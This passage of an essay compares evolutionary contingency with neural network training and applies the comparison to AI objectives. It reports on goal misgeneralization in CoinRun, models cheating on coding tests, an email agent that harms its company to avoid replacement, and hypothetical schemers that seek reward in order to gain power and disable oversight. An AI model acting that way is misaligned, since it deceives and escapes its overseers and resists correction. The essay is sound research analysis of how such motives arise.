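The founders differed in fitness on maltose, but their descendants reached similar fitness whatever their history. Cell size, which was only weakly correlated with fitness, depended more on history and chance. We would expect this pattern on a fitness ridge, because selection removes only the differences that affect fitness.

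The 12 founders had been separate for only 2,000 generations, and older differences may be harder to erase. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount (2018) reviews experiments of this kind and finds that repeatable outcomes are common if we count changes in the same gene as repeats, even when the exact mutations differ. But lineages become less likely to converge under selection as they accumulate differences. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues report that both distant ancestry and recent adaptation affect fitness, but only recent adaptation does so predictably. Distant ancestry may therefore give us a reason to expect two populations to differ, but not much help in predicting how.

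### Retraining networks with different seeds

Developers can repeat a training run with a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. In most studies, the seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy varied little between seeds, except in two runs of the largest model in which the loss spiked during training.

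Individual answers varied more. On two science quizzes, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For a question with four equally popular answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. These are small models, so some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, and the κ values may exaggerate how much the models' knowledge differs.

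*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the starting weights and the data order, separately and then together, in a model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Apparently either change is enough to send training along a different path, and adding the other makes little further difference. Each condition had only five runs, so each figure is uncertain by roughly a third.

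Random seeds have larger effects on behaviour that the training data do not determine. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that the starting weights and the data order did not affect accuracy on inputs similar to the training data, but had about equal effects on accuracy on other kinds of input. There, accuracy often differed between runs by at least 10 per cent, and in the most extreme case by more than 90 per cent. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly in benchmark accuracy even when the data order was fixed. Their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, was relatively stable.

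Training as a whole may still follow a regular course. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked how much different kinds of text contributed at each stage of training. The broad pattern held when either the starting weights or the data order changed, though it may have been slightly more sensitive to data order.

### A lottery in pretraining

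*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the bacterial experiment. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as labels, so each model had to work out their relative positions from the statements. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed cities from the two regions.

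The final pretraining losses were all within 5 per cent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, with the data in a different order each time. In the bacterial experiment's terms, differences between pretrained models measure history and differences between the 14 repeats measure chance. History had a much larger effect than chance, except in models of middling quality, where chance mattered too.

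Most models also learned the fine-tuning task well, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new examples that did not mix regions. As with fitness in the bacteria, history had little lasting effect on what training directly improved, but it affected a behaviour that fine-tuning did not determine.

Yang and Park combined the starting weights of ten training runs with one another's data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights. They therefore could not attribute a good result to lucky starting weights or a lucky data order alone.

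They traced the difference to each model's internal activity for the cities, which in good models resembled a map. They trained two poor models to reproduce the internal activity of a good one, both before and during fine-tuning, and accuracy on the mixed test rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they instead trained a poor model to imitate the good model's outputs, accuracy stayed at about 0.07. The models' histories had therefore left differences that were largely hidden in their outputs on the pretraining text.

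In another experiment, the pretraining data never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. The models formed two separate maps, and later training on the missing relations did not usefully join them in any of 25 attempts. Copying the internal activity of a model with a single map worked better. In the linear example, more training on both tasks removes the effect of order, but here the same kind of data was less useful when it came late. Much longer training might have joined the maps.

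These are tiny networks in an artificial world, but Yang and Park also reproduced the benefit of copying internal activity in language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. In the smaller model, accuracy on a reasoning test rose from 0.256 to 0.403, but only when they copied activity from the deep layers.

### When does training forget its start?

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from random weights whose overall scale varied 25-fold. With stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, every network learned at least 99.5 per cent of the training labels, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. With Adam, accuracy varied by only 4.3 percentage points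 across the same scales. With well-tuned stochastic gradient descent, which used a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, accuracy no longer depended on the initial scale.

The number of passes is a poor measure of how much a network's starting weights have faded, because the rate of fading also depends on weight decay. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Any part of a starting weight that the loss does not maintain therefore shrinks to about e^(−ηλn) of its size after n steps. With η = 0.005 and λ = 0.01, less than 1 per cent is left after 100,000 steps. With no decay and an exactly flat ridge, all of it remains after the same number of steps.

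Das and colleagues averaged over ten seeds at each scale, so they measured only how well training removes the effect of the starting weights' size. A training recipe that does this well might still preserve the differences between individual seeds that Yang and Park found.

### Do low-loss paths make history unimportant?

Separately trained networks have different weights but are often connected by paths along which the training loss stays low. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found such paths, which curve through parameter space, between trained image classifiers. Even if good solutions form one connected region, the choice among them may still matter.

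The line y = ax + b shows why this does not follow. A straight segment of perfect fits joins the flat and steep solutions described earlier, so no barrier separates them, but they make different predictions at x = 3. The segment also doesn't imply that training will move from one solution to the other, since the gradient is zero everywhere on it.

Two solutions separated by a barrier can also behave identically. In the earlier example with output ab and loss ½(ab − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same output, but any path between them passes through a = 0, where the loss is ½.

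Paths between two outcomes help show whether something could later erase the effect of history. Weight decay or batch noise can move a network along a connected ridge, and drift can do the same to a population, but a barrier would obstruct this movement. Frankle and colleagues (2020) used straight paths to find out when a network's region becomes fixed. They trained copies of a network with different data orders. Copies that had first shared a short period of training could usually be joined by a low-loss straight line, while copies that separated at the very beginning often could not. Early chance events seem to determine the region, and later ones the position within it. A developer still has to compare two networks' outputs on inputs outside the training data to learn whether networks in the same region behave alike.

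### History stored in variation

History affects where a network or population is. It can also affect the direction in which each moves most easily, by changing the network's kernel or the population's genetic covariance matrix G.

Suppose two outputs share a weight c, so that z₁ = u₁c and z₂ = u₂c. At the start, c = 1 and u₁ = u₂ = 0, so the kernel is the identity matrix, and a small step that raises one output does not change the other. Gradient descent with very small steps then trains both outputs to 1, ending with c² = 2 and u₁² = u₂² = 0.5. The kernel now has rows (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5).

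Pressure to raise only the first output now also raises the second, by a fifth as much as the first. If the targets had been 1 and −1, the same pressure would lower the second. The kernel now reflects how the two outputs rose together during training, so the network responds 1.5 times as strongly to pressure for a joint change as to pressure for an opposed one. Machine learning researchers use "feature learning" to mean changes in a network's internal structure that reshape the kernel this way.

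A common measure of the result is kernel–target alignment,

yᵀΘy / (|y|² ‖Θ‖)

where y is the list of target outputs and ‖Θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the kernel's squared entries. In the example, alignment with (1, 1) rises from 0.71 to 0.83, while alignment with (1, −1) falls from 0.71 to 0.55.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, tracked this measure in several small networks. They trained each network from the same starting point to roughly the same loss at different learning rates, and found that larger learning rates produced greater alignment. Most of the gain came at the edge of stability, while the largest curvature was falling. In a four-layer network, alignment rose by about 0.003 to 0.0065 per step in those periods, and changed by between −0.0014 and 0.0003 per step while the curvature was rising. So two networks with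 the same starting point, the same data and nearly the same loss can differ in what they will learn easily next.

In biology, selection can reshape G = JMJᵀ through M, by changing which alleles are common and which occur together, or through J, by favouring genes that alter development. Plain gradient descent can act only through J. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* (Stansfield and Parsons, 2024) argues that G is predictive only from one generation to the next, and cites a study that found a different G in every generation. It also cites a meta-analysis in which G, and particularly the direction with the most variance, was broadly similar in 74 per cent of studies comparing treatments, sexes, populations or species. In rodents, evolution stayed aligned with that direction for 6.5 million years before departing from it.

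These findings are more compatible than they seem. The amount of variance can fluctuate as alleles become common or rare, while the main direction persists because it depends on development, which usually changes slowly. But the direction can evolve too. Stansfield and Parsons note that G tended to differ between species under divergent selection and also differed between forms of a wildflower from different habitats. They conclude that developmental bias is both a cause and a consequence of how lineages diverge.

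### Can evolution prepare for new environments?

If selection shapes variation to fit past environments, it might also produce variation that is useful in future ones. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, describe the conventional view that this is impossible because selection cannot favour a trait for benefits that have not yet occurred, and answer it with an analogy to learning. A network trained on some examples often handles new ones correctly, without foresight, because the old and new examples share a structure.

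The mechanism resembles that in the shared-weight example. If gene A is highly active and the environment favours a high value of a trait that gene B controls, a mutation that makes A activate B raises fitness immediately. Selection therefore tends to link traits that it has repeatedly favoured together, and later mutations in A will change both traits.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, simulated this process. Each organism had a list of initial gene activities and a table of regulatory interactions, which together determined how it developed into an insect-like adult with four body parts. Fitness depended on how closely the adult matched a target that switched at regular intervals. Each part had two useful forms, and eight combinations of these forms were possible targets, but the population evolved under only three of them. A mutation spread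 if it raised fitness on the current target, and otherwise disappeared before the next mutation arose.

Kouvaris and colleagues then fixed the evolved interactions and gave the organisms random initial activities, to see which adults development tended to produce. The result depended on how often the target had switched during a total of 24 million generations:

| Generations between switches | What development produced |
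|---|---|
| 2 | one compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | all three targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| 2,000,000 | the first two targets |
| 4,000,000 | only the first target |

The last row shows strong path dependence. In the linear example, the latest task had the most influence. Here, the population adapted so thoroughly to the first environment that its development could hardly produce anything else, even after millions of generations in the others.

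No rate of switching led development to produce the whole family. With a switch every 20,000 generations, the match to the full family improved for a while and then worsened, as development specialized in the three targets it had evolved under. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting. Adding noise to the targets only delayed it. A fitness penalty that increased with the square of each interaction's strength, which corresponds to weight decay, prevented overfitting, but development still did not produce the whole family.

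A penalty proportional to the absolute strength of each interaction, which removes weak interactions entirely, worked much better. Development then produced all eight members of the family, including one that was missing under every other condition. Populations with these interactions also adapted faster to new targets. However, almost doubling the penalty prevented development from learning anything.

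The simulation shows that short-sighted selection can produce useful variation for environments that a population has never encountered. But its targets suit the method unusually well. Their body parts vary independently, so removing weak links between the parts is the right simplification. If future environments required new relationships between the parts, removing weak links might make adaptation harder.

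### Do larger systems generalize better?

*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) draws a nearly opposite lesson from machine learning. As a network grows, its error on new examples often falls, rises to a peak when it has just enough parameters to fit the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Frank proposes that large gene regulatory networks benefit in the same way, and predicts that yeast should generalize better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single cells. A similar curve can appear over training time, so he also expects older regulatory circuits to work across a wider range of conditions than recent ones.

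Frank's argument and the simulation are compatible in principle. A large network can have many parameters and still compute something simple if training tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit. A penalty on interactions creates a similar bias directly, but Frank's argument requires selection to favor simple solutions without one. In the simulation without a penalty, fit to new environments got worse and did not recover, although the model may have been too small or the run too short for a second descent.

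Frank presents no new data, and a comparison of species would be hard to interpret because multicellular organisms differ from bacteria in population size, generation time and many other ways besides the size of their regulatory networks. Old circuits have also evolved in more environments than new ones, which could make them general without double descent. A better test would be to repeat simulations like those of Kouvaris and colleagues with regulatory networks of very different sizes.

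### Selection for useful variation

Some accounts go further and claim that selection favours lineages because their variation is useful. Suppose the environment changes every 2,000 generations, and one lineage readapts 20 generations sooner than another each time. If being poorly adapted lowers fitness by 5 per cent, the faster lineage has an average advantage of 0.05 × 20 / 2,000, or 0.0005 per generation. In a population of 1,000, drift would largely outweigh an advantage this small. Any constant fitness disadvantage of the same size would cancel it.

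Recombination weakens this sort of selection further. An allele that raises the chance of useful mutations benefits from them only while it is inherited with them. Recombination separates them within a few generations unless they are close together on a chromosome. In an asexual population they stay together indefinitely, so selection for useful variation should be most effective there.

The simulation by Kouvaris and colleagues avoids these objections because it has no competing lineages. Each interaction spread because it improved the match to the current target, and its effect on future variation was a by-product. The objections therefore count against the claim that useful variation evolves because it will be useful later, but such variation could still evolve for other reasons.

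Gradient descent on a single network has no competing lineages either, so any improvement in the kernel's usefulness for later tasks is also a by-product. Developers can add selection by training several models and keeping the one that fine-tunes best, but they would have to fine-tune them all to identify it, since pretraining loss can be a poor guide. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss in Yang and Park's experiment, only two were among the 15 that later reached an accuracy of at least 0.30.

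### How long does a forecast last?

A forecast from G or a kernel holds until the matrix changes enough to alter the prediction. Lande's equation often predicts the size of the response reasonably well over tens of generations if the population is large and many genes affect the trait. The direction with the most variance can remain informative for far longer, but a biologist who relies on it over millions of years assumes that development and selection will stay much the same.

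The distance a network has moved is a better guide to whether a kernel's forecast still holds than the number of steps it has taken. According to the initial kernel in the example with the shared weight, training one output never affects the other. In fact, the side effect is less than 1 per cent of the direct effect when both outputs have risen to 0.1, and 20 per cent when they reach 1. A single kernel may therefore remain accurate throughout a short fine-tuning run that changes behaviour slightly, but probably not throughout a run that teaches a new skill.

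Forecasts made late in pretraining should stay accurate for longer than early ones. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far a model's internal encoding of grammar and meaning rotated between successive checkpoints (copies saved during training). The rotation increased until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then declined to around 20 degrees by the end of training at step 143,000. They did not measure the kernel, but the kernel depends on the same internal activity.

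A developer can test how long a forecast stays valid by recalculating the kernel after a short stretch of training and checking whether the side effects still rank in the same order. If they do, the next check can come later. Repeating the run with several seeds would be a better way to predict the end of a long run, though a handful may not be enough. Only about 5 per cent of Yang and Park's models reached an accuracy of 0.30, so a developer who trained ten would have a 57 per cent chance of getting none that did.

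## Can a model's objective be treated as a trait under selection?

A developer who compares training runs usually wants to know each model's objective as well as how accurate it will be. The objective is what the model's behaviour is organised to bring about, including in situations absent from training. Every fly has a wing length, and selection can act on that trait in every generation. Training may not be able to act on a model's objective in the same way, because it acts only on what the model does in training situations, and models with different objectives may do the same things there.

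*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every set of situations that training draws on. (A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.) Models that pursue either objective perfectly then have the same loss, so they lie on a ridge. The paper also proves that, if the two objectives differ substantially elsewhere, training may produce a model that pursues the unintended one in new situations. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. The proof shows only that misgeneralization is possible, and predicting it requires knowing where on the ridge training stops.

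An objective is also a short description that fits many entries of the output vector z at once, rather than an entry itself. The vector has an entry for every output in every situation, but none for "wants the coin". If a bird flees from every hawk it meets, we might say that it fears hawks, or that it fears any short-necked shape overhead. Both descriptions fit the bird's behavior until it sees a short-necked bird that isn't a hawk.

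The closest thing to a trait is what the model does in one particular conflict between the objectives. If training contains no such conflict, this behavior's entry in β is zero, but training can still change it as a correlated response because it is an ordinary output. However, we have good reason to attribute an objective to a model only if the same objective predicts its choices in many different conflicts.

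### The coin and the right-hand end

Suppose an agent in a simple game sees two cues and must go left or right. The coin cue is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The end cue is always 3, because the end of the level is always to the right. Under a linear policy, the agent multiplies the cues by weights w₁ and w₂ and goes right if the sum is positive.

In training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the cues are always (1, 3). If the target score is 1, any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Each gradient step is proportional to (1, 3), so training from zero weights stops at (0.1, 0.3). The coin then contributes 0.1 to the score and the end contributes 0.9, a ratio of 1 to 9. This is the square of the ratio between the cues, because the larger cue also gets a proportionally larger weight.

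| Weights (coin, end) | Score in training | Score with the coin on the left | Direction taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | left, to the coin |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | 0.8 | right |
| (0, 0.33) | 1 | 1 | right |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | right |

The last policy in the table avoids the coin, and its training score is as good as the others'. Gradient descent reaches the second policy, a mixture of coin-seeking and end-seeking, because, by the ridge theorem, it finds the perfect fit closest to its starting point. If a very close coin produced a cue of −10 instead of −1, the score would be −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and this policy would turn back for the coin. In a test with only distant coins, it would have appeared to seek only the end of the level.

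The starting point can reverse the result. If earlier training has given the coin a weight of c, the same training leads to a score of 0.8 − 1.8c when the coin is on the left. The policy therefore moves toward the coin when c is above about 0.44.

A few informative examples can also reverse it. Suppose 2 per cent of the training examples have the coin on the left and a target of −1. Only the weights (1, 0) now fit every example, so the ridge has shrunk to a point. With a learning rate of 0.1, the policy fits the ordinary levels almost at once but takes about 80 steps to start turning left for the coin. Halving the share of conflicting examples roughly doubles that number of steps.

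### CoinRun

The example simplifies a well-known experiment in reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses a level full of obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still played skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

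Success rates alone can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the relocated coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent achieved by a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random. The difference could come from the agent's greater skill at avoiding lava and monsters rather than from any interest in coins.

A later study, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), addressed this problem by also scoring policies on the unintended goal. Nearly all the policies did well on levels where the two goals agreed. On levels that distinguished the goals, policies with low scores on the true goal had high scores on the unintended one, although training had never rewarded it. These policies were still competent, which a simple failure to cope with new levels would not explain.

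Small amounts of variety are sometimes enough to prevent the failure, but no fixed amount is safe to assume. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved results by placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze with cheese near one corner as the reward, the agents still relied on location until the cheese's possible positions covered a fairly large region.

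They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The reward had favoured neither colour nor shape, but the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had followed colour.

Their most awkward result for anyone who wants to measure a single objective is that two parts of one agent learned different things. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, but neither had learned to value the coin.

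### Predictive cues and available cues

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective or that give more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, which produced people who tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. To make predictions from ease of learning, we need to measure it separately from how well a cue predicts reward.

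In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied which features image and data classifiers rely on. They call a feature predictive if it reliably indicates the right label, and available if a model can easily extract it from the input. They built datasets with two hidden features, made one more available by amplifying it, and compared trained networks with the statistically best classifier. When both features were 90 per cent predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the more available feature.

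Linear models had little bias on these datasets, unlike in the coin example, because the two features sometimes disagreed. When cues disagree often enough to determine both weights, tripling a cue's scale changes how fast a linear model learns it but not its final contribution, because its final weight falls to a third. The 1 to 9 ratio requires cues that agree exactly, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun.

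For networks with one layer of ReLU units, Hermann and colleagues use the tangent kernel to derive a rule for which feature the network favours. It favours the feature with the larger product aμ. Here a is the feature's amplification, and μ is the distance of its average from the boundary between the classes, in standard deviations. A feature that is 90 per cent predictive has μ = 1.28, and one that is 85 per cent predictive has μ = 1.04. The rule therefore implies that the network favours the less predictive feature once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The rule depends on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias. To get a clear bias when comparing network sizes, Hermann and colleagues used an amplification ratio of 64.

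Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, nonetheless find that shortcuts can dominate linear networks, even after training has converged. They vary how common a type of example is instead of how large a cue is. In the simplest version of their model, the examples form clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions. The final weight on a cluster's direction has size

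πm / (s + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and s is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and s = 0.5, a cluster with 95 per cent of the data has a weight of 0.66, and one with 5 per cent has a weight of 0.09. With almost no variance within clusters, both weights are close to 1.

The data favour the shortcut and these weights minimize the loss, so the effect is not an implicit bias in the strict sense. A developer can change what the data favour by giving the rarer examples more weight, but not when two cues always agree, because then there are no rarer examples to reweight.

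### Language models with two possible motives

The closest language-model version of the coin example uses documents to set the starting point. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents about the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents explained the preferences by a wish for affordable things, and the second's by a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies in the same way on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

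Training of this kind, between pretraining and fine-tuning, is called midtraining. Li and colleagues also used it against a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent learns that the company may replace it, and it can do harm to prevent this. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on conversations that show good behaviour reduced the rate of harmful actions from 54 to 7 per cent in one Qwen model and from 68 to 5 per cent in another. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced the rates to 14 and 48 per cent respectively.

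Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how long such an effect survives. They trained models to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximized profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the charter and profit later favoured different crews, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the more profitable crew 92 per cent of the time.

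The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model's charter choices fell to 13 per cent, and the second model's profit choices fell to 46 per cent. In the linear example, too, ambiguous examples leave the effect of earlier training in place, but a few conflicting ones remove the freedom that effect depends on. The altered charter model also acted like a mixture of motives, following the charter less often as the charter's crew became more expensive.

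In ordinary conversation, however, this model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as the unaltered model's. A developer who only asked the models about their priorities would have missed the change. This is another reason not to treat a model's stated objective as a measure of what guides its actions.

Reinforcement learning weakened the midtrained motive even without conflicting examples. In a Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, charter midtraining raised choices that followed the charter by 34 per cent over a control when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 per cent when followed by reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of midtraining on misaligned documents also tended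 to disappear after the model learned to reason.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions with a single random seed and in a simple setting, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. The linear example also does not explain the effect of reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data, so a slight initial preference can change which actions appear in that data.

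Changing the learning schedule may have less effect than changing the data. Zhang and colleagues tried different schedules for one of the fine-tuning tasks that cause emergent misalignment, to look for other solutions. They found no strong runs that were better aligned in general and had a similar or lower training loss. The ridge theorem implies the same for a linear model. However, their failed search is weak evidence that no such solutions exist.

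### The behavioral selection model

In these experiments, the researchers chose the two rival objectives. For a general-purpose model, someone first has to identify which objectives are serious candidates. The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris try to do this with their behavioral selection model by asking what training rewards.

The units of selection are cognitive patterns, parts of a model's computation that influence its actions, such as a habit of reasoning about how a grader will score an answer. Training strengthens a pattern if it leads to actions that earn reward. A pattern is fit to the extent that its actions during training cause it to have influence once the model is deployed. So the fittest patterns, whatever their aims, are those that lead to the actions training reinforces most.

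Quite different motives can meet this condition. A fitness-seeker's goal is influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward. A schemer has a different long-term goal, perhaps power, and seeks reward because a model that scores badly will not get the chance to pursue that goal. A kludge is a mixture of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour, such as flattering users and tailoring code to the known tests.

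If each of these produces the best possible behaviour in training, they lie on a ridge, but they can still act very differently later. A schemer might disable oversight once it could get away with it, while a kludge made for ordinary coding tasks would probably not pursue any elaborate plan. One of the model's authors later emphasized that two systems that cheat on the same tests may pose very different risks, depending on why they cheat.

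Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the first family further. One fitness-seeker might want reward for the whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another might care only about the return on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the two are equal, so training can't distinguish the two motives. But the second fitness-seeker might be less willing to cooperate with its later actions in a plan to seize control of the reward.

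Developers can tell which motive a model has only when the possible motives lead to different actions, as they did when the coin was moved. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A model that wants reward in the current episode should accept, while one that wants influence in deployment should decline, because accepting would probably lead developers to retrain it. The test works only if the model believes the developers, and training against the test's results might just teach the model not to believe them.

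*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test that changes the model's beliefs instead. A model that always skips difficult software tests may have learned only that trick, whereas a reward-seeker should change its behaviour when its beliefs about what earns reward change. The researchers used synthetic documents to alter beliefs about the grader in two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and in the original models they came from. Both cheating models were more sensitive to these beliefs than their originals. Two models are a small sample, but the test targets the expected difference between reward-seeking and habit.

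### What fills the gap left by selection?

When several motives are equally fit, Mallen and Shlegeris's model needs something else to choose between them, which they call implicit priors. Redwood Research suggests two. Training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because it gets reinforced in more situations. It may also favour fitness-seekers over schemers, because a schemer needs extra reasoning about why reward serves its real goal, and this reasoning might atrophy if training never makes use of it. (Whether we can instead compare how many possible objectives of each kind there are is a separate dispute.)

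Both suggestions are about constraint, so the theory in earlier sections can make them more precise. For the first, suppose the tendency to act well in each of N tasks is the sum of a general drive g and a habit specific to that task. Training on every task contributes to g, while each habit is trained only by its own task, so gradient descent from zero raises g N times as fast as any habit. If the sum must reach 1, g ends at N/(N + 1), which is half of the total with one task and nine tenths with nine. Only g carries over to a new task, for which the model has no specific habit.

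This supports Redwood Research's argument but does not single out reward as the general goal. A drive to do what users really want would gain just as much if it earned the same reward in every task. It would fall behind only on tasks where the grader rewards something users do not want.

Unused reasoning may not atrophy. In plain gradient descent, parameters that don't affect the training loss have no gradient, so the reasoning would stay as it was. It shrinks if developers use weight decay or if training on other things disturbs it. Even then, a schemer's extra reasoning might use the same general planning ability that ordinary tasks require, which training would maintain.

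### When does reward-seeking spread?

A motive must also become common before others make it unnecessary. In a toy model of this race, let p be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about reward, a the success rate of those attempts and b the success rate of all others. The average reward is

R = pa + (1 − p)b

Training can raise R by making reward-seeking more common or by improving the local skill, b. If separate parameters control the log-odds of p and of b, plain gradient ascent raises the log-odds of p at rate p(1 − p)(a − b) and the log-odds of b at rate (1 − p)b(1 − b).

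If reward-seeking starts as 1 per cent of attempts and succeeds 90 per cent of the time throughout, while other attempts initially succeed 50 per cent of the time, reward-seeking is better at first, but the local skill begins to improve about 60 times as fast. Reward-seeking loses its advantage once the local skill also reaches 90 per cent, and by then it has risen only from 1 to about 1.02 per cent of attempts.

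The outcome changes if the model trains in many environments and reward-seeking carries over between them but local skills do not. Each environment then adds to the same push on p. With about 58 environments, reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts before the local skills catch up. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1 per cent of attempts instead of 1 per cent, this takes about 570 environments. More varied training might therefore produce reward-seekers, even though variety prevented goal misgeneralization in CoinRun.

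This prediction depends on the optimizer. Under the natural policy gradient, the number of environments cancels out, and reward-seeking rises from 1 per cent to about 1.4 per cent whether there is one environment or a thousand. Language models are usually trained with neither method in its pure form, so the toy model doesn't show whether diversity has this effect in practice.

It does show what a theory of constraint must add to the behavioral selection model. Selection supplies the difference a − b, so the theory must supply the starting value of p, how far each motive transfers between environments, and how the optimizer scales each update. A developer could estimate the starting value by sampling the model and the transfer from gradients. Both estimates would still require a way to tell which attempts involve reward-seeking, and a model may not write its motives down.

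### Reflection

The main objection to the behavioral selection model is that a capable system might change its objective by thinking about it. One of the model's authors has since accepted that the model leaves out this kind of reflection, and that reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Humans are a reason to take the objection seriously, because much of what they want comes from culture and not directly from natural selection.

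Redwood Research gives two reasons why fitness-seeking might not survive reflection. A system that cares only about its current reward has little reason to preserve that concern, so even a weak long-term goal might gradually replace it. The concept of reward may also no longer clearly determine what the system should pursue once it can completely control its own reward process.

If reflection occurs during training, its results still affect which actions earn reward, and training can strengthen or weaken the patterns of thought that produced them. In deployment, a model may save its conclusions in notes or pass them to other copies while its parameters stay fixed. Its objective can then change without any gradient step, and neither the kernel nor the training loss predicts the direction of that change.

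## Which predictions about trained objectives does the analogy support?

No theory of training covers a model that revises its objective by reflection after training. But most arguments about the objectives of future models concern training itself, and several borrow from evolution. Five inferences need to be considered separately because they rest on different premises, and only one holds in general. A more hopeful possibility is that constraint could keep a model from learning a dangerous objective.

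### Objectives that training leaves open

The most modest inference is that the training objective alone does not determine the model's objective. If two objectives lead to the same actions throughout training, the loss is the same for both. This is true of gradient descent, natural selection and random search, and the argument does not depend on a G matrix or a kernel.

Networks usually do well on new examples, but classifiers that fit the training data and fail on new examples also exist. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. They usually lay close in parameter space to the networks that ordinary training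 found, one of which classified 98.5 per cent of new cases correctly. Ordinary training therefore avoided these nearby bad fits for some reason other than its loss.

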